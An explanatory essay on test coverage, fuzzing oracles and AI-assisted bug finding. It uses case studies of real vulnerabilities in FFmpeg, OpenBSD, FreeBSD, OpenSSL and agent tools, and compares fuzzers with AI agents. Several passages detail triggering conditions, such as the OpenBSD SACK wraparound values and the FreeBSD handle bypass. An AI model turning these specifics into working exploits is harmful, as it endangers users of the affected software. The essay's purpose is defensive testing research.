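Language models now write many tests, and researchers often judge those tests by their coverage. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the earlier kind of study with 101,123 tests written by 11 models. It used 318 Java methods from Defects4J, each with a real bug and a corrected version. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the buggy one.

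When the researchers gave the models the corrected code, models whose tests had higher branch coverage also detected more bugs. The correlation across models was 0.86, about the same as for the mutation score, and it persisted when each suite had 5 or 10 tests. This comparison has only 13 data points, and some are the same model run with and without extended reasoning. Within a single model's tests, the correlation was typically below 0.2. As with the Java projects, coverage was a better guide to bug detection when comparing sources of tests than when comparing sets of tests from one source.

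When the models saw the buggy code, coverage was only weakly related to bug detection, even across models. One of the methods was meant to compare two pieces of text, but it returned "not equal" if Java stored the same text in two different forms. A model that saw the correct code wrote a test asserting that the two were equal, but when given the buggy code, it wrote a test asserting that they were not. The second test reached the fault and triggered it, but passed because it expected the wrong answer.

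Mutation testing can't fix this. Suppose a model reads the faulty withdrawal check and writes a test asserting that the function should refuse (100, 100, 200). The test passes. If a mutation tool then changes `<` to `<=`, it repairs the function. The test now fails, so the tool counts the repair as a detected mutant. A test with the right assertion would fail on the original program, and mutation testing normally requires tests that pass there. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't calculate mutation scores for the buggy code.

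The models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at detecting when code doesn't do what its name suggests. But the results also depend on whether the code is correct when the model writes the tests. Tests derived from correct code can catch mistakes introduced later, but to find a mistake that is already there, the model needs other evidence of what the code should do.

### What a coverage figure can show

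Tests can't reveal faults in code they don't run, so low coverage shows a gap in testing, but high coverage doesn't rule one out. At 90% statement coverage, the fitted line from the GitHub projects predicts a mutation score of about 78%, but a suite with the same coverage and no assertions would score close to zero.

Coverage is therefore more trustworthy when it results from ordinary testing than when it is a target. The developers in the GitHub study mostly wrote tests to check their programs, so the amount of code their tests ran was a reasonable sign of how much they had checked. A developer or AI agent who has to reach 90% coverage can do so by calling functions and ignoring the results. Google's approach makes this harder by using mutants to look for weak tests in code that is already covered. Chen and colleagues describe this approach as similar to their best strategy.

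Neither measure can detect missing code. If the programmer had forgotten the withdrawal limit, the function would be `return amount <= balance`. Three tests, (100, 50, 200), (100, 100, 200) and (100, 150, 200), would give it full coverage and detect every mutant that replaces `<=` with a different comparison. The function would still let a customer with 100 in the account and a limit of 20 withdraw 50.

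## Whether missed bugs were never triggered or never recognised

Mutation studies average over thousands of planted faults, but they can't show why a particular real bug survived years of testing. A few famous bugs have public fixes and detailed write-ups, so we can follow them through the four steps and see whether their testers needed different inputs or a better oracle.

### A video frame with 65,536 slices

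Nearly every large video service relies on the FFmpeg library to read and convert video. In 2026, Mythos Preview found a memory error in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format. According to Carlini and colleagues, the underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a security flaw.

H.264 divides each frame into macroblocks, which are squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and groups the macroblocks into slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edges between macroblocks, it sometimes needs the pixels of a neighbouring macroblock, but only if both belong to the same slice. It checks this with a table that holds a slice number for every position in the frame:

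1. FFmpeg sets every entry to 65535, the largest number that fits in 16 bits. This marks positions that belong to no slice.
2. As it decodes each macroblock, it replaces the marker with the number of that macroblock's slice.
3. Each row of the table has one spare entry, which stands for a position outside the picture and keeps the marker.
4. For a macroblock at the left edge of the frame, FFmpeg compares the current slice number with a spare entry. In slice 3 the two numbers differ, so it correctly concludes that there is no neighbour.
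5. In slice 65535 the two numbers match. FFmpeg treats the missing neighbour as real and writes to memory before the start of the buffer it meant to use.

Real videos use a few slices per frame, but the slice counter had 32 bits and no upper limit, so a malicious file with 65,536 slices in one frame could reach step 5. Since the fix in March 2026, FFmpeg rejects any slice numbered 65535 or higher. Carlini and colleagues think an attacker would have struggled to do more than crash the program.

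Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of a programme to secure important software, adds that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The announcement doesn't name the tools or the line. If the line is the comparison in step 4 and runs once per macroblock, five million runs is not many. Each 1920 × 1080 frame has 8,160 macroblocks, so about 25 seconds of ordinary video would reach that number.

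The runs behind the five-million figure almost certainly never triggered the failure, because the comparison gives the right answer in every slice before number 65535. A sanitizer would have detected the error if it had occurred. The note on the fix in FFmpeg's public change history, *Commit graph*, calls the error a "heap-buffer-overflow", the name that AddressSanitizer prints for this kind of memory error. The same history credits continuous fuzzing with ten other fixes between 6 and 15 March 2026, many of them for out-of-bounds access and similar errors. FFmpeg's fuzzers therefore very probably already had a suitable oracle but lacked an input that would trigger the error.

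That input is hard to produce by mutation. *Detecting a 21-Year-Old FFmpeg Vulnerability Using LLM-Augmented Datalog Analysis* (Rawat, 2026) points out that every slice needs a valid header and that a macroblock in slice 65535 has to be at the edge of the frame. In a valid video each slice contains at least one macroblock, so the frame would measure at least 4,096 by 4,096 pixels. Even at eight bytes per slice, the file would be half a megabyte. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* notes that most fuzzers limit input size, in AFL's case to 1 MB.

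Coverage doesn't help a fuzzer reach 65,536 slices. AFL puts all hit counts of 128 or more in one bucket, so once a file has 128 slices, adding more doesn't count as progress. A fuzzer could do better with what GitHub calls value coverage, which divides a variable's possible values into ranges and rewards inputs that reach a new range. If each range were twice as large as the one before, the fuzzer would need only nine more steps to get from 128 slices to 65,536. But tracking every variable this way would produce far too many paths, so someone has to choose which ones matter. GitHub describes this choice as mostly a matter of experience, but an agent that reads the code could also make it.

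Reading the code can reveal a danger without producing an input that triggers it. After the bug became public, Rawat looked for it again with a tool that combines a language model and formal rules. A follow-up, *FFmpeg H.264 decoder slice table sentinel collision*, used only the compiled program and cost less than $12. It found the clash between the marker and the slice number but rated it "plausible-unverified", because it had no file that made the program fail. The rules had also been refined after a first attempt missed the connection, so this is weak evidence that the tool would have found an unknown bug.

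### Two comparisons that should never both be true

The oldest bug in Anthropic's first announcement was in the TCP code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. In 1998 OpenBSD added selective acknowledgement (SACK), which lets a receiver also report ranges that arrived after a gap. The sender keeps a list of the gaps, called holes. If it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list contains one hole, from 11 to 14.

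When a new range arrives, OpenBSD removes any holes the range fills. If the range starts beyond everything reported so far, OpenBSD also adds a new hole to the end of the list. The code checked that the end of the range was plausible but didn't check the start. Carlini and colleagues explain that the missing check is usually harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging 1 to 10.

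The crash happens only if one range both removes the only hole and adds a new one. Removing the old hole empties the list, so the code tries to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer exists. The range must start at or before the old hole to remove it, but after the highest byte reported so far to add a new one. That byte comes later than the old hole, so no ordinary number satisfies both conditions.

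TCP's byte numbers have 32 bits, however, and start again from zero when they run out. To allow for this, OpenBSD decides whether a comes before b by subtracting them and looking at the sign:

(int)(a − b) < 0

Here `int` means a signed 32-bit number, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. The method works as long as a and b are less than 2³¹ apart. Suppose the hole starts at byte 1,000, the highest reported byte is 1,500, and an attacker sends a range that starts at 2,147,485,048, which is 2³¹ + 1,400:

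| Comparison | True difference | As a signed 32-bit number | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the range start before the hole? | 2,147,484,048 | −2,147,483,248 | yes |
| Does byte 1,500 come before the range? | −2,147,483,548 | −2,147,483,548 | yes |

The first difference is too large for the format and wraps round to a negative number, so both conditions hold and the system crashes. With these figures, 501 of the 4.3 billion possible starting values satisfy both conditions, or about one in 8.6 million. Other checks on the range may rule out some of these values.

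This was also a failure to trigger. Ordinary connections run the SACK code all the time, and the bug crashes the whole machine, so nobody could overlook it. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, thinks the crash has probably never happened in practice and notes that fuzzers would also have had to produce a range start about 2³¹ away. But a fuzzer can hit a one-in-8.6-million case. A driver that opened a connection, created exactly one hole and then varied the start of the range might have found the bug within hours. It's unclear whether anyone had tried this.

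The official patch from OpenBSD (2026) adds two checks. One ignores any range that starts before the oldest unacknowledged byte, and the other confirms that the list still has a last hole before the code adds to it. The old code had a comment that the last hole was "not NULL", meaning that it existed, but nothing enforced this.

Turning that comment into an assertion would not have helped much, because the assertion would fail only on inputs that already crash the system. An assertion about the start of the range would have been far more useful. About half of all randomly chosen starts would violate it, so almost any fuzzer that reached this code would have exposed the missing check, although many of its alarms would have been about harmless ranges. A better oracle can therefore sometimes catch a bug whose crashing input is hard to find, if it checks the program's state earlier. This would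 not have worked for FFmpeg, because an assertion that slice numbers stay below 65535 would fail only on the same enormous frames.

Some bugs survive because test inputs never reach them. Carlini and colleagues describe a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server of the FreeBSD operating system. The server copied up to 400 bytes from a network packet into a space with room for 96. A long enough packet would overflow the space, but before copying, the server rejected any packet without a 16-byte handle belonging to a current client.

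An attacker could register as a client without logging in, but still had to work out the handle, which depended on the machine's identity number and start time. Mythos Preview found another request that needs no login and reveals enough to calculate the identity number and estimate the start time. A fuzzer that sent mutated packets without a valid handle could have run indefinitely without executing the faulty copy. The advice to reach more code is right in this case, and a fuzz driver would have followed it by registering as a client first.

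### One input, two verdicts

Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, shows how much finding a bug can depend on the oracle. OpenSSL lets one computer send another a short "heartbeat" message to check that the connection still works. The message contains some data and a number giving the data's length, and the receiving computer sends the data back. OpenSSL didn't check that the number was correct. If it was in the thousands but the message held only a few bytes, the receiving computer filled the rest of its reply with whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords or encryption keys. The bug was in OpenSSL's releases from March 2012 until it became public in April 2014.

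An ordinary run doesn't reveal the bug, because the server reads memory it shouldn't, sends a normal-looking reply and keeps working. Reading past the end of a buffer usually doesn't crash a program (Böck, 2015, *How Heartbleed could've been found*).

Böck tested whether a fuzzer could have found Heartbleed. AFL, the fuzzer he used, could only mutate files at the time, so he wrote a small program in which two copies of OpenSSL set up an encrypted connection with each other and saved each message to a file. AFL then mutated the first of these messages, and the program used the mutated file in place of the original. He compiled the last vulnerable version of OpenSSL with AddressSanitizer. After about six hours of fuzzing, AddressSanitizer stopped the program and reported that the heartbeat function had tried to read 32,768 bytes, running past the end of a 17,736-byte block of memory.

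The same file would probably have passed on an ordinary build of OpenSSL. It reached the fault, triggered it and affected the reply, but only the sanitizer made the effect visible. Böck reports that AddressSanitizer makes programs about 1.8 times slower, compared with about 20 times for Valgrind, an older tool for finding memory errors. Valgrind is therefore hardly practical for a fuzzer that has to run a program millions of times, but AddressSanitizer is fast enough.

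A test suite that only set up normal connections would never have triggered Heartbleed, even with a sanitizer, because computers normally state the correct length. Codenomicon, one of the bug's two original discoverers, found it with a fuzzer built specifically for this protocol. A check on meaning, such as requiring the reply to contain exactly the data in the request, could have replaced the sanitizer, but the test would still have needed a message with a false length.

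Tests like Böck's can be influenced by hindsight. He tried not to use what he knew about Heartbleed, but he knew which version of OpenSSL contained it. He also cautions that AFL was barely known when the bug was discovered, and that he had failed to get an earlier version of AFL to work with AddressSanitizer. Wheeler (2015), in the mailing-list message *Re: Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!*, quotes AFL's creator, Michal Zalewski, who was pleased but wrote that he tries to be sceptical of such claims about other tools and should be equally sceptical of claims about his own.

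A later case justifies that caution. SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* examines a bug in the image library libwebp that OSS-Fuzz had missed. Its first version reported that a better fuzzing setup had found the bug. The author, the lead developer of AFL++, withdrew this claim after discovering that a partly corrupted file had accidentally been included among the seeds.

### Wrong results that look normal

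No general-purpose sanitizer would help with a program that runs without errors but does something forbidden. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in tools, which are small programs that an AI agent can call, for example to read a file or fetch a web page. The agent chooses the tool and its inputs based on a written description.

In one of their examples, a tool is described as reading files within a workspace, a folder set aside for the agent. Someone gives it the path `../../etc/passwd`. Each `..` means "go up one folder", so the path leads out of the workspace to a system file that lists the computer's user accounts. The tool opens the file, returns its contents and reports success. It has not crashed or misused memory, and many other programs normally open this file, so this is a failure only because the tool's description limits it to the workspace.

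This failure takes little effort to trigger, since paths of this kind are among the first things a security tester tries. A fuzzer could produce thousands of them and report nothing. The method of Ananto and colleagues, also called ToFu, therefore takes its rules from the tools' own descriptions:

1. A language model reads the description and decides what each input represents, such as a path, a web address or a database query.
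2. ToFu selects matching checks from a collection of 74. A path, for instance, gets a check that the tool stays inside its folder.
3. A fuzzer generates inputs that are likely to break the rule.
4. Where possible, ToFu records which files, programs and network addresses the tool actually uses. For tools that it can't observe from inside, it checks whether they accept inputs that they should refuse.

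The language model helps choose the checks and the first inputs, but it doesn't judge the results. Ananto and colleagues ran ToFu on 3,405 tools from 273 servers and verified bugs in 343 tools, about one in ten, from 118 of the servers. The rules depend on the tools' descriptions, so if a description didn't say that a tool stays in its folder, ToFu would raise no alarm when the tool left it, even if users assumed that it wouldn't.

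A login function that admits the wrong person also fails without any visible error. Suppose a website lets people sign in with a password or through another company's account, but its login function doesn't check the password for people who normally use the second method. Anyone who enters such a person's email address and any password gets in. The function returns a valid user record, exactly as it does after a correct login. A fuzzer would register a successful run, perhaps with new coverage, and might save the input without reporting a bug. A test that checks whether a wrong password is refused would catch the bug, but only if it uses an affected account. When Mythos Preview found ways to log in without a password, it used its knowledge of what a login function is for as the oracle.

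A bug can also be both almost impossible to trigger and silent when triggered. The Fuzzing Project, a website about fuzzing open-source software, describes an error in OpenSSL's function for squaring very large numbers that gave a wrong result for only one input in 2¹²⁸. At the ten trillion inputs a day that OSS-Fuzz ran in its first months, random testing would need around 10²³ years to hit one. Even then, the error would go unnoticed unless the test had the correct answer to compare against. Ordinary multiplication could supply that answer, but it would not help find the input. Proving that the function returns the correct square for every input would avoid both problems.

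### Comparing the bugs

The "reached" and "triggered" columns describe ordinary tests and fuzzing, as far as public accounts let us tell. The "visible" column describes what happens once something triggers the bug.

| Bug | Reached | Triggered | Visible | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg slices | yes, reportedly five million times | no | yes, memory error | a frame with 65,536 slices |
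| OpenBSD SACK | yes, in normal use | no crash known | yes, system crash | a range starting about 2³¹ away, or an earlier check on the start |
| FreeBSD file server | only with a valid handle | no overflow known | yes, with a sanitizer | a fuzz driver that registers as a client first |
| Heartbleed | by heartbeat messages | only by false lengths | only with a sanitizer or a check on the reply | malformed messages and one of those checks |
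| OpenSSL squaring | yes | by one input in 2¹²⁸ | no | a proof of correct results |
| File tool | yes | by any path leading outside | no | a rule taken from the tool's description |
| Login function | yes | by affected accounts | no | a test that expects a refusal |

Higher line coverage would have helped most with the FreeBSD bug. In FFmpeg and OpenBSD, the faulty code was already running, but testers needed unusual values to trigger the bugs, which reasoning about the code could supply. To recognise the bugs in the file tool and the login function, testers needed a rule about what the program is for. Reasoning can supply that rule too, but so can a person who writes it as a test.

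The table can't show how common each kind of bug is, because the people who found them were looking for particular kinds. Carlini and colleagues mostly looked for memory errors in heavily tested programs, where others had already found most of the easy bugs. Such a search should turn up bugs that a sanitizer can recognise but that are hard to reach or trigger. Ananto and colleagues looked for bugs that a crash detector would miss, where code doesn't behave as promised, so their search was bound to find failures of recognition.

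GitHub's examples of bugs that survived years of fuzzing also come from security research and mostly involve memory errors, but fuzzing missed them at different steps. GStreamer, a media framework, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. Its two fuzz drivers covered only about 19% of the code. Fuzzing missed a serious flaw in DjVuLibre, a library that Ubuntu's standard document viewer used, because OSS-Fuzz's build of the related project left the library out. In other cases, fuzzing reached the code but could not trigger the bug. One flaw in the XML library libxml2 needs an input larger than 2 GB. Another, in the PDF library Poppler, needs a counter to go up 2³² times, which took 12 hours in a demonstration, while fuzzers often allow each run only a few milliseconds.

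Even within FFmpeg, the bug with 65,536 slices may not be typical. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-TJ0ZJHM6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* (2026) reports another error that Mythos Preview found, which a file of only 336 bytes can trigger. It occurs when FFmpeg copies subtitles from one format to another, so a fuzzer that tests only the decoders would never reach it. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-8E67XSC7 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* (2026) reports an error in an audio decoder that has its own fuzz driver. Three separate fuzzing runs reproduced the error through that driver, so more fuzzing time might have been enough to find it.

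## How fuzzing and language models compare on the same code

The bugs that one method finds don't show how well another would have done on the same program. Two comparisons from late 2026 come closer to showing this. Google counted the security flaws that a fuzzer and an AI agent each found in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, over the same six months. Anthropic tried four methods on 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed.

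### A fuzzer and an agent on V8

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google regularly runs on V8. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, generates whole programs for them to run. Many copies work around the clock, and the first usually start testing a change to V8 within a few hours. Big Sleep, Google's AI agent, reviews the latest changes once a day and writes a test program for each bug it finds.

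Which tool did better between April and September 2026 depends on what counts as a bug:

| What Groß counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep's total includes many configuration problems that were real but had little effect on security, such as a faulty mechanism for blocking unsafe settings. The second row includes duplicates and reports of intended behaviour. For example, one Fuzzilli report was opened and closed on 11 May without any developer touching it. It was probably a second report of a known bug. Its list of function calls at the moment of the crash differed slightly from the original's, so the sorting software treated it as new, and the crash disappeared when developers fixed the original bug.

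For the last row, Groß therefore kept only vulnerabilities that had at least one fix and that nobody had marked as duplicates or intended behaviour. About 21% of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports and 47% of Big Sleep's passed this filter. Groß calls the result roughly a tie, and chance could easily produce a gap of eight between counts of this size (the standard deviation of the difference is about √(37 + 45) ≈ 9). Even a tie is a change from 2024. Fuzzilli is designed for a particular target, and according to SecurityWeek, Big Sleep's team thought then that such a fuzzer would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

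The two tools mostly found different bugs, with an overlap of only 25%. If that is a share of all the distinct vulnerabilities, the tools found about 16 in common, while Fuzzilli alone found 21 and Big Sleep alone found 29. Groß warns that this kind of comparison tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that when one tool reports a bug quickly, developers fix it before the other tool can find it. Project Zero, the Google security team that made the comparison, therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to estimate how many both methods could have found. The estimated overlap was roughly 60%, so only one method could have found the other 40% or so.

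Both tools sent their findings through ClusterFuzz, a Google system that sorts crashes before filing reports, so they had largely the same oracle, or way of deciding what counts as a bug. A program that only made V8 return 2 instead of 5, like one of the bugs AFuzz found, would probably not have counted. The comparison therefore mainly tests how well each tool reaches and triggers bugs. Big Sleep matched a mature, specialised fuzzer at this without needing any advantage in recognising wrong results. Both tools also concentrated on newly added code, so the figures are weaker evidence about old bugs that years of fuzzing have missed.

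Experience with Java programs suggests why the two methods find different bugs. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes language models as good at building structured inputs, such as a valid ZIP archive with malicious contents, and at inferring from the code what conditions an input must meet. Fuzzers can quickly try millions of variations. Agents and a fuzzer found seven vulnerabilities in the team's benchmark only by working together. CODE-AUGUR also benefits from combining the two, by having a fuzzer attack an agent's assumptions. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* reports that CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more bugs than other agent systems, including Team Atlanta's Atlantis.

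Groß recommends using both methods but does not compare their cost per bug. Google has put some work into making ClusterFuzz efficient but has not yet done the same for Big Sleep.

### Twenty-one logic bugs, with and without the rule

Anthropic's comparison was about bugs that a crash detector would miss. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, describes the set-up. Nine of the bugs came from the database SQLite, eight from image-png, a library for PNG images, three from the compression library zstd and one from Brotli, another compression library. All had become public between 2016 and 2026. The researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each fix and had it use four methods:

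- In agentic code review, the model reads the code and looks for flaws.
- In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to show step by step that the code is correct. A step that it can't justify may point to a bug. No proof-checking program verifies the argument.
- In LLM-assisted fuzzing, a fuzzer generates the inputs and the model supplies checks on the results.
- In LLM-driven symbolic execution, an engine treats the inputs as unknowns, as in algebra, and calculates which values would lead to a particular result.

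An attempt to prove the withdrawal check correct would fail where the amount equals the balance, revealing the input that exposes the fault. With symbolic execution, a tester can use the engine to find values that satisfy the bank's rule but that the function rejects. In every solution the amount equals the balance, so the engine finds in one step what random numbers would produce once in billions of tries. But both methods require the tester to supply the bank's rule.

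The researchers ran each method three times on each bug. In every run the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs. The researchers scored these afterwards, counting the bug as found if any input gave different results in the old and fixed versions. In the "blind" trials, the model had to work out the program's rules from the code. In the "informed" trials, the researchers told it which rule the bug broke.

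| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The count of 13 bugs for symbolic execution is misleading because the model found them by reading the code, and the engine confirmed only two. Anthropic concludes that "the simplest methods worked best".

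When the model had the rule, its proof attempts led to a failing input for every bug. The missing rule had therefore been the main obstacle in 13 cases. This supports the argument that testers should put more effort into writing down what programs are supposed to do.

With the rule, the model could write a check for the exact failure, but fuzzing still missed 20 of the 21 bugs. This doesn't support the idea that a better oracle is enough to make fuzzing work. Most likely, the fuzzer rarely or never triggered the missed bugs, as with the FFmpeg bug that takes a video frame of 65,536 slices to trigger. Some of the model's checks may also have been wrong, or the fuzzer may have needed more time or a better driver.

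The researchers gave the model the one rule that the code broke, so the rule served as an oracle and also showed the model where to look. A maintainer who writes down a program's rules may produce hundreds without knowing whether the code breaks any of them, so the rules would probably help the model less.

### How far the 21 bugs can be trusted

The scoring could count a lucky guess as a success. Someone who suspected no fault in the withdrawal check could submit 1,000 random combinations of numbers from 0 to 10, and dozens would expose it. The researchers assumed that successful inputs came from correct reasoning about the rule. Most probably did, since fuzzing could submit just as many inputs and found nothing in the blind trials. That suggests few bugs were easy to hit by accident.

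Seventeen of the 21 bugs came from two projects, and the difference between 11 and 8 in the blind trials could easily be due to chance. The choice of bugs may also have put fuzzing at a disadvantage. People have fuzzed SQLite for years, and SecurityWeek reports that Google thought AFL had reached "a natural saturation point" there. The bugs left to find are disproportionately ones that fuzzers miss. A set of bugs from code nobody had fuzzed might give a very different result.

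A custom fuzzer with a good oracle can also do much better than a general one. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) discusses a bug in Rust's library for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The pattern `.abb|b` matches either any character followed by "abb", or a single "b". In the text "zabb", the library returned only "b" instead of the whole text. Another programmer's fuzzer had missed this bug because it had no oracle for the right answer. matklad recommends differential testing against a slower, simpler version of the same algorithm.

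matklad's own fuzzer found a different bug in that version first and then the one with "zabb". The post calls this a very weak argument, since matklad knew about the bug beforehand, although the second bug is some evidence that the approach works more generally. The pattern and the text are both only a few characters long, so a fuzzer can plausibly generate them. In a case like this a better oracle may be all that's missing, whereas for most of Anthropic's 21 bugs it wasn't enough.

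The models may also have read about the 21 bugs during training. To check this, the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code, and newer models remembered some of them (Antipov, 2026, *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*). Better memory could therefore explain some of the improvement in blind code review, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 bug, Opus 4.5 found 5, Mythos 5 found 11, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15.

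Memory can't explain all of the models' results. The models also found 316 bugs in the old versions that weren't part of the test. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of these, but the other 127 were new, and Anthropic is reporting them.

### New bugs in Rust, Linux, macOS and Caliptra

The researchers also used the two most successful methods on current software. In the Rust compiler, the attempted proofs turned up several dozen ways to break the language's safety rules. Rust promises that code will not use memory after freeing it unless the programmer marks the code as "unsafe". Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, describes a five-line program that breaks this promise:

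1. The program begins to take a reference to one element of a two-dimensional array, which needs two index numbers.
2. While calculating the second number, it moves the inner array somewhere else and frees its memory.
3. The reference now points to freed memory, but the compiler has accepted the program.

The mistake had been in the compiler since April 2019. The compiler doesn't crash when it accepts the program, so a fuzzer that monitors only the compiler would miss the failure. But Miri, which checks Rust programs for invalid memory use, reports an error when it runs the accepted program. People already had an oracle for this failure, but they didn't have the five-line program to run it on.

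The same method found more than 100 bugs in Linux's eBPF verifier. eBPF lets people load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the verifier is supposed to reject any program that could do something dangerous. *Fuzzing the Verifier with a Test Oracle* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025) explains that fuzzers are good at finding memory errors and kernel warnings, but struggle here because there is usually no sign of trouble when the verifier wrongly accepts a program. One remedy is to trace an accepted program as it runs and record the actual values of its variables, so a tool can compare them with what the verifier concluded.

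One of the eBPF bugs, from 2020, let an ordinary user gain extra privileges. A valid pointer, or memory address, is never zero. Antipov explains that the verifier wrongly relied on this rule even when a program compared only the pointer's lower 32 bits with zero. Those bits can all be zero when the full address isn't, as in the 64-bit address 4,294,967,296. The verifier could therefore allow a dangerous memory read.

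Code review found the other two. A helper program for Finder, the file manager in macOS, let any local user change the owner of system files and take full control of the computer. Apple attributed this to a race condition, in which the result depends on the timing of events. In Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips, an attacker could swap the firmware after the chip checked it but before it loaded. The wrong firmware could then load normally, without triggering a crash detector. Apple and Caliptra's developers have fixed both bugs.

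These findings show that reasoning can find new logic bugs in important software, but Anthropic didn't run a fuzzer alongside the model here.

### Reports that come with a demonstration

A tool that finds many bugs is less useful if developers have to sort through many false alarms. Neither comparison measured false alarms well, because Groß counted only bugs that developers had fixed and Anthropic's scoring had no penalty for wrong inputs. The best evidence comes from developers who received reports.

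Over two weeks in February 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports about the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had searched nearly 6,000 files. Anthropic first checked each finding by hand, but Mozilla encouraged the company to send everything in bulk, even when it wasn't sure a crash mattered for security. VPN Central's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 helped uncover 22 Firefox vulnerabilities* counts 22 security flaws and 90 other bugs, which add up to the 112 reports. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla had fixed more than 100 of the bugs by early March.

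The reports were easy to check because they came with small test cases that reproduced the problem. Mozilla called these test cases critical, according to SC Media. A perfect score is less surprising when a tool reports only crashes it has already triggered. Only about one in five of the bugs was a security flaw, so a crash alone didn't show how serious a bug was.

radare2, a free toolkit for analysing compiled programs, had a similar experience with a much larger batch. pancake (2026), in *Myths in R2Land*, tells how the project's maintainer signed up for Anthropic's free scanning service and received 372 reports two weeks later. They came with inputs that reproduced the bugs and logs from AddressSanitizer. The maintainer could test every report and found no false alarms. radare2 has over a million lines of code and had already been through years of fuzzing with memory checkers, as well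 as a round of fixes earlier in 2026 for bugs that OpenAI's tools had found.

Not all of the 372 were memory errors. One report included a malicious patch file that could run commands on the user's computer even when the user had turned on the sandbox, a restricted mode meant to prevent this. The maintainer could confirm the bug by trying the file. A demonstration can therefore confirm a logic bug too, as long as people agree on the rule it breaks, and few people would dispute that a sandbox should stop files from running arbitrary commands.

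The patches that came with the reports were less reliable than the reports. They often fixed the symptom but not the cause, overlooked design decisions, or missed similar bugs nearby. pancake notes that an input that reproduces a bug proves something is wrong, but choosing the right fix requires understanding how the code is supposed to work.

### Reports that depend on reading

curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, had a worse experience. In May 2026, its developers received the results of a scan with Mythos that listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, a post by curl's lead developer, describes what happened when the project's security team spent several hours on them. One was a real vulnerability of low severity and one was an ordinary bug. The other three were false alarms about limitations that curl's documentation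 already described.

The scan had worked differently from the ones for Firefox and radare2. Agents read the files, and the main agent then checked each possible finding by rereading the source. Running the code might not have prevented the three false alarms, though, because the agents seem to have been right about what the code did but wrong to treat it as a vulnerability. A second reading can miss that mistake, and so can a test that demonstrates the behaviour. The obvious remedy is to check each finding against the documentation, as one would with the Easter function.

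The scan also listed about twenty bugs that it didn't class as vulnerabilities, and the developer found "barely any false positives" among them. Across all the findings, perhaps one in eight, or slightly more, was a false alarm. That is much better than the three in five among the supposed vulnerabilities, but worse than the results for Firefox and radare2.

Some of the difference may come from how many bugs each project had left. Suppose an agent raises three false alarms in every project it scans. If it also finds 297 real bugs, 1% of its reports are false. If it finds only two, 60% are false. curl's developers had already made 200 to 300 fixes in less than a year because of other AI tools, on top of years of fuzzing and audits. The lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than those earlier tools, but also wrote that AI tools are far better at finding mistakes than traditional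 code analysers. They can detect code that contradicts its comment or violates a network protocol.

### The missing false-alarm rate

Before the curl scan, *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Lie, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic had published Mythos's successes without saying how often the model wrongly flagged code before anyone filtered the results. Anthropic had said that security contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Schneier and Lie call this impressive but incomplete, because they couldn't tell whether the reports were representative. They add that researchers testing similar models found that a model which detects nearly every real bug also reports convincing but imaginary ones in code that developers have already fixed.

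Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch* similarly complains that Anthropic extrapolated its claim of thousands of severe vulnerabilities from those 198 reviews.

Outside reviewers judged about 91% of the reports they checked to be real, according to Help Net Security, which answers part of the objection. But they checked less than a tenth of the model's candidates, and those may not be typical of the rest. Anthropic's second agent could also discard weak reports before the reviewers saw them, so 91% isn't necessarily the unfiltered rate that Schneier and Lie wanted.

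Ray Dillinger commented on their essay that models were improving so quickly that its points about false alarms might be out of date within a month or two. The radare2 reports from October fit this prediction, but they came with demonstrations, so they don't show how often a newer model is wrong when it only reads the code. In one of the few published measurements of reports without a crash, 56% of the sampled reports from the agent that tested Python packages in 2025 were valid. Running current models on code from before and after known fixes would measure false alarms more directly, because any report of the old bug in the fixed code would be wrong.

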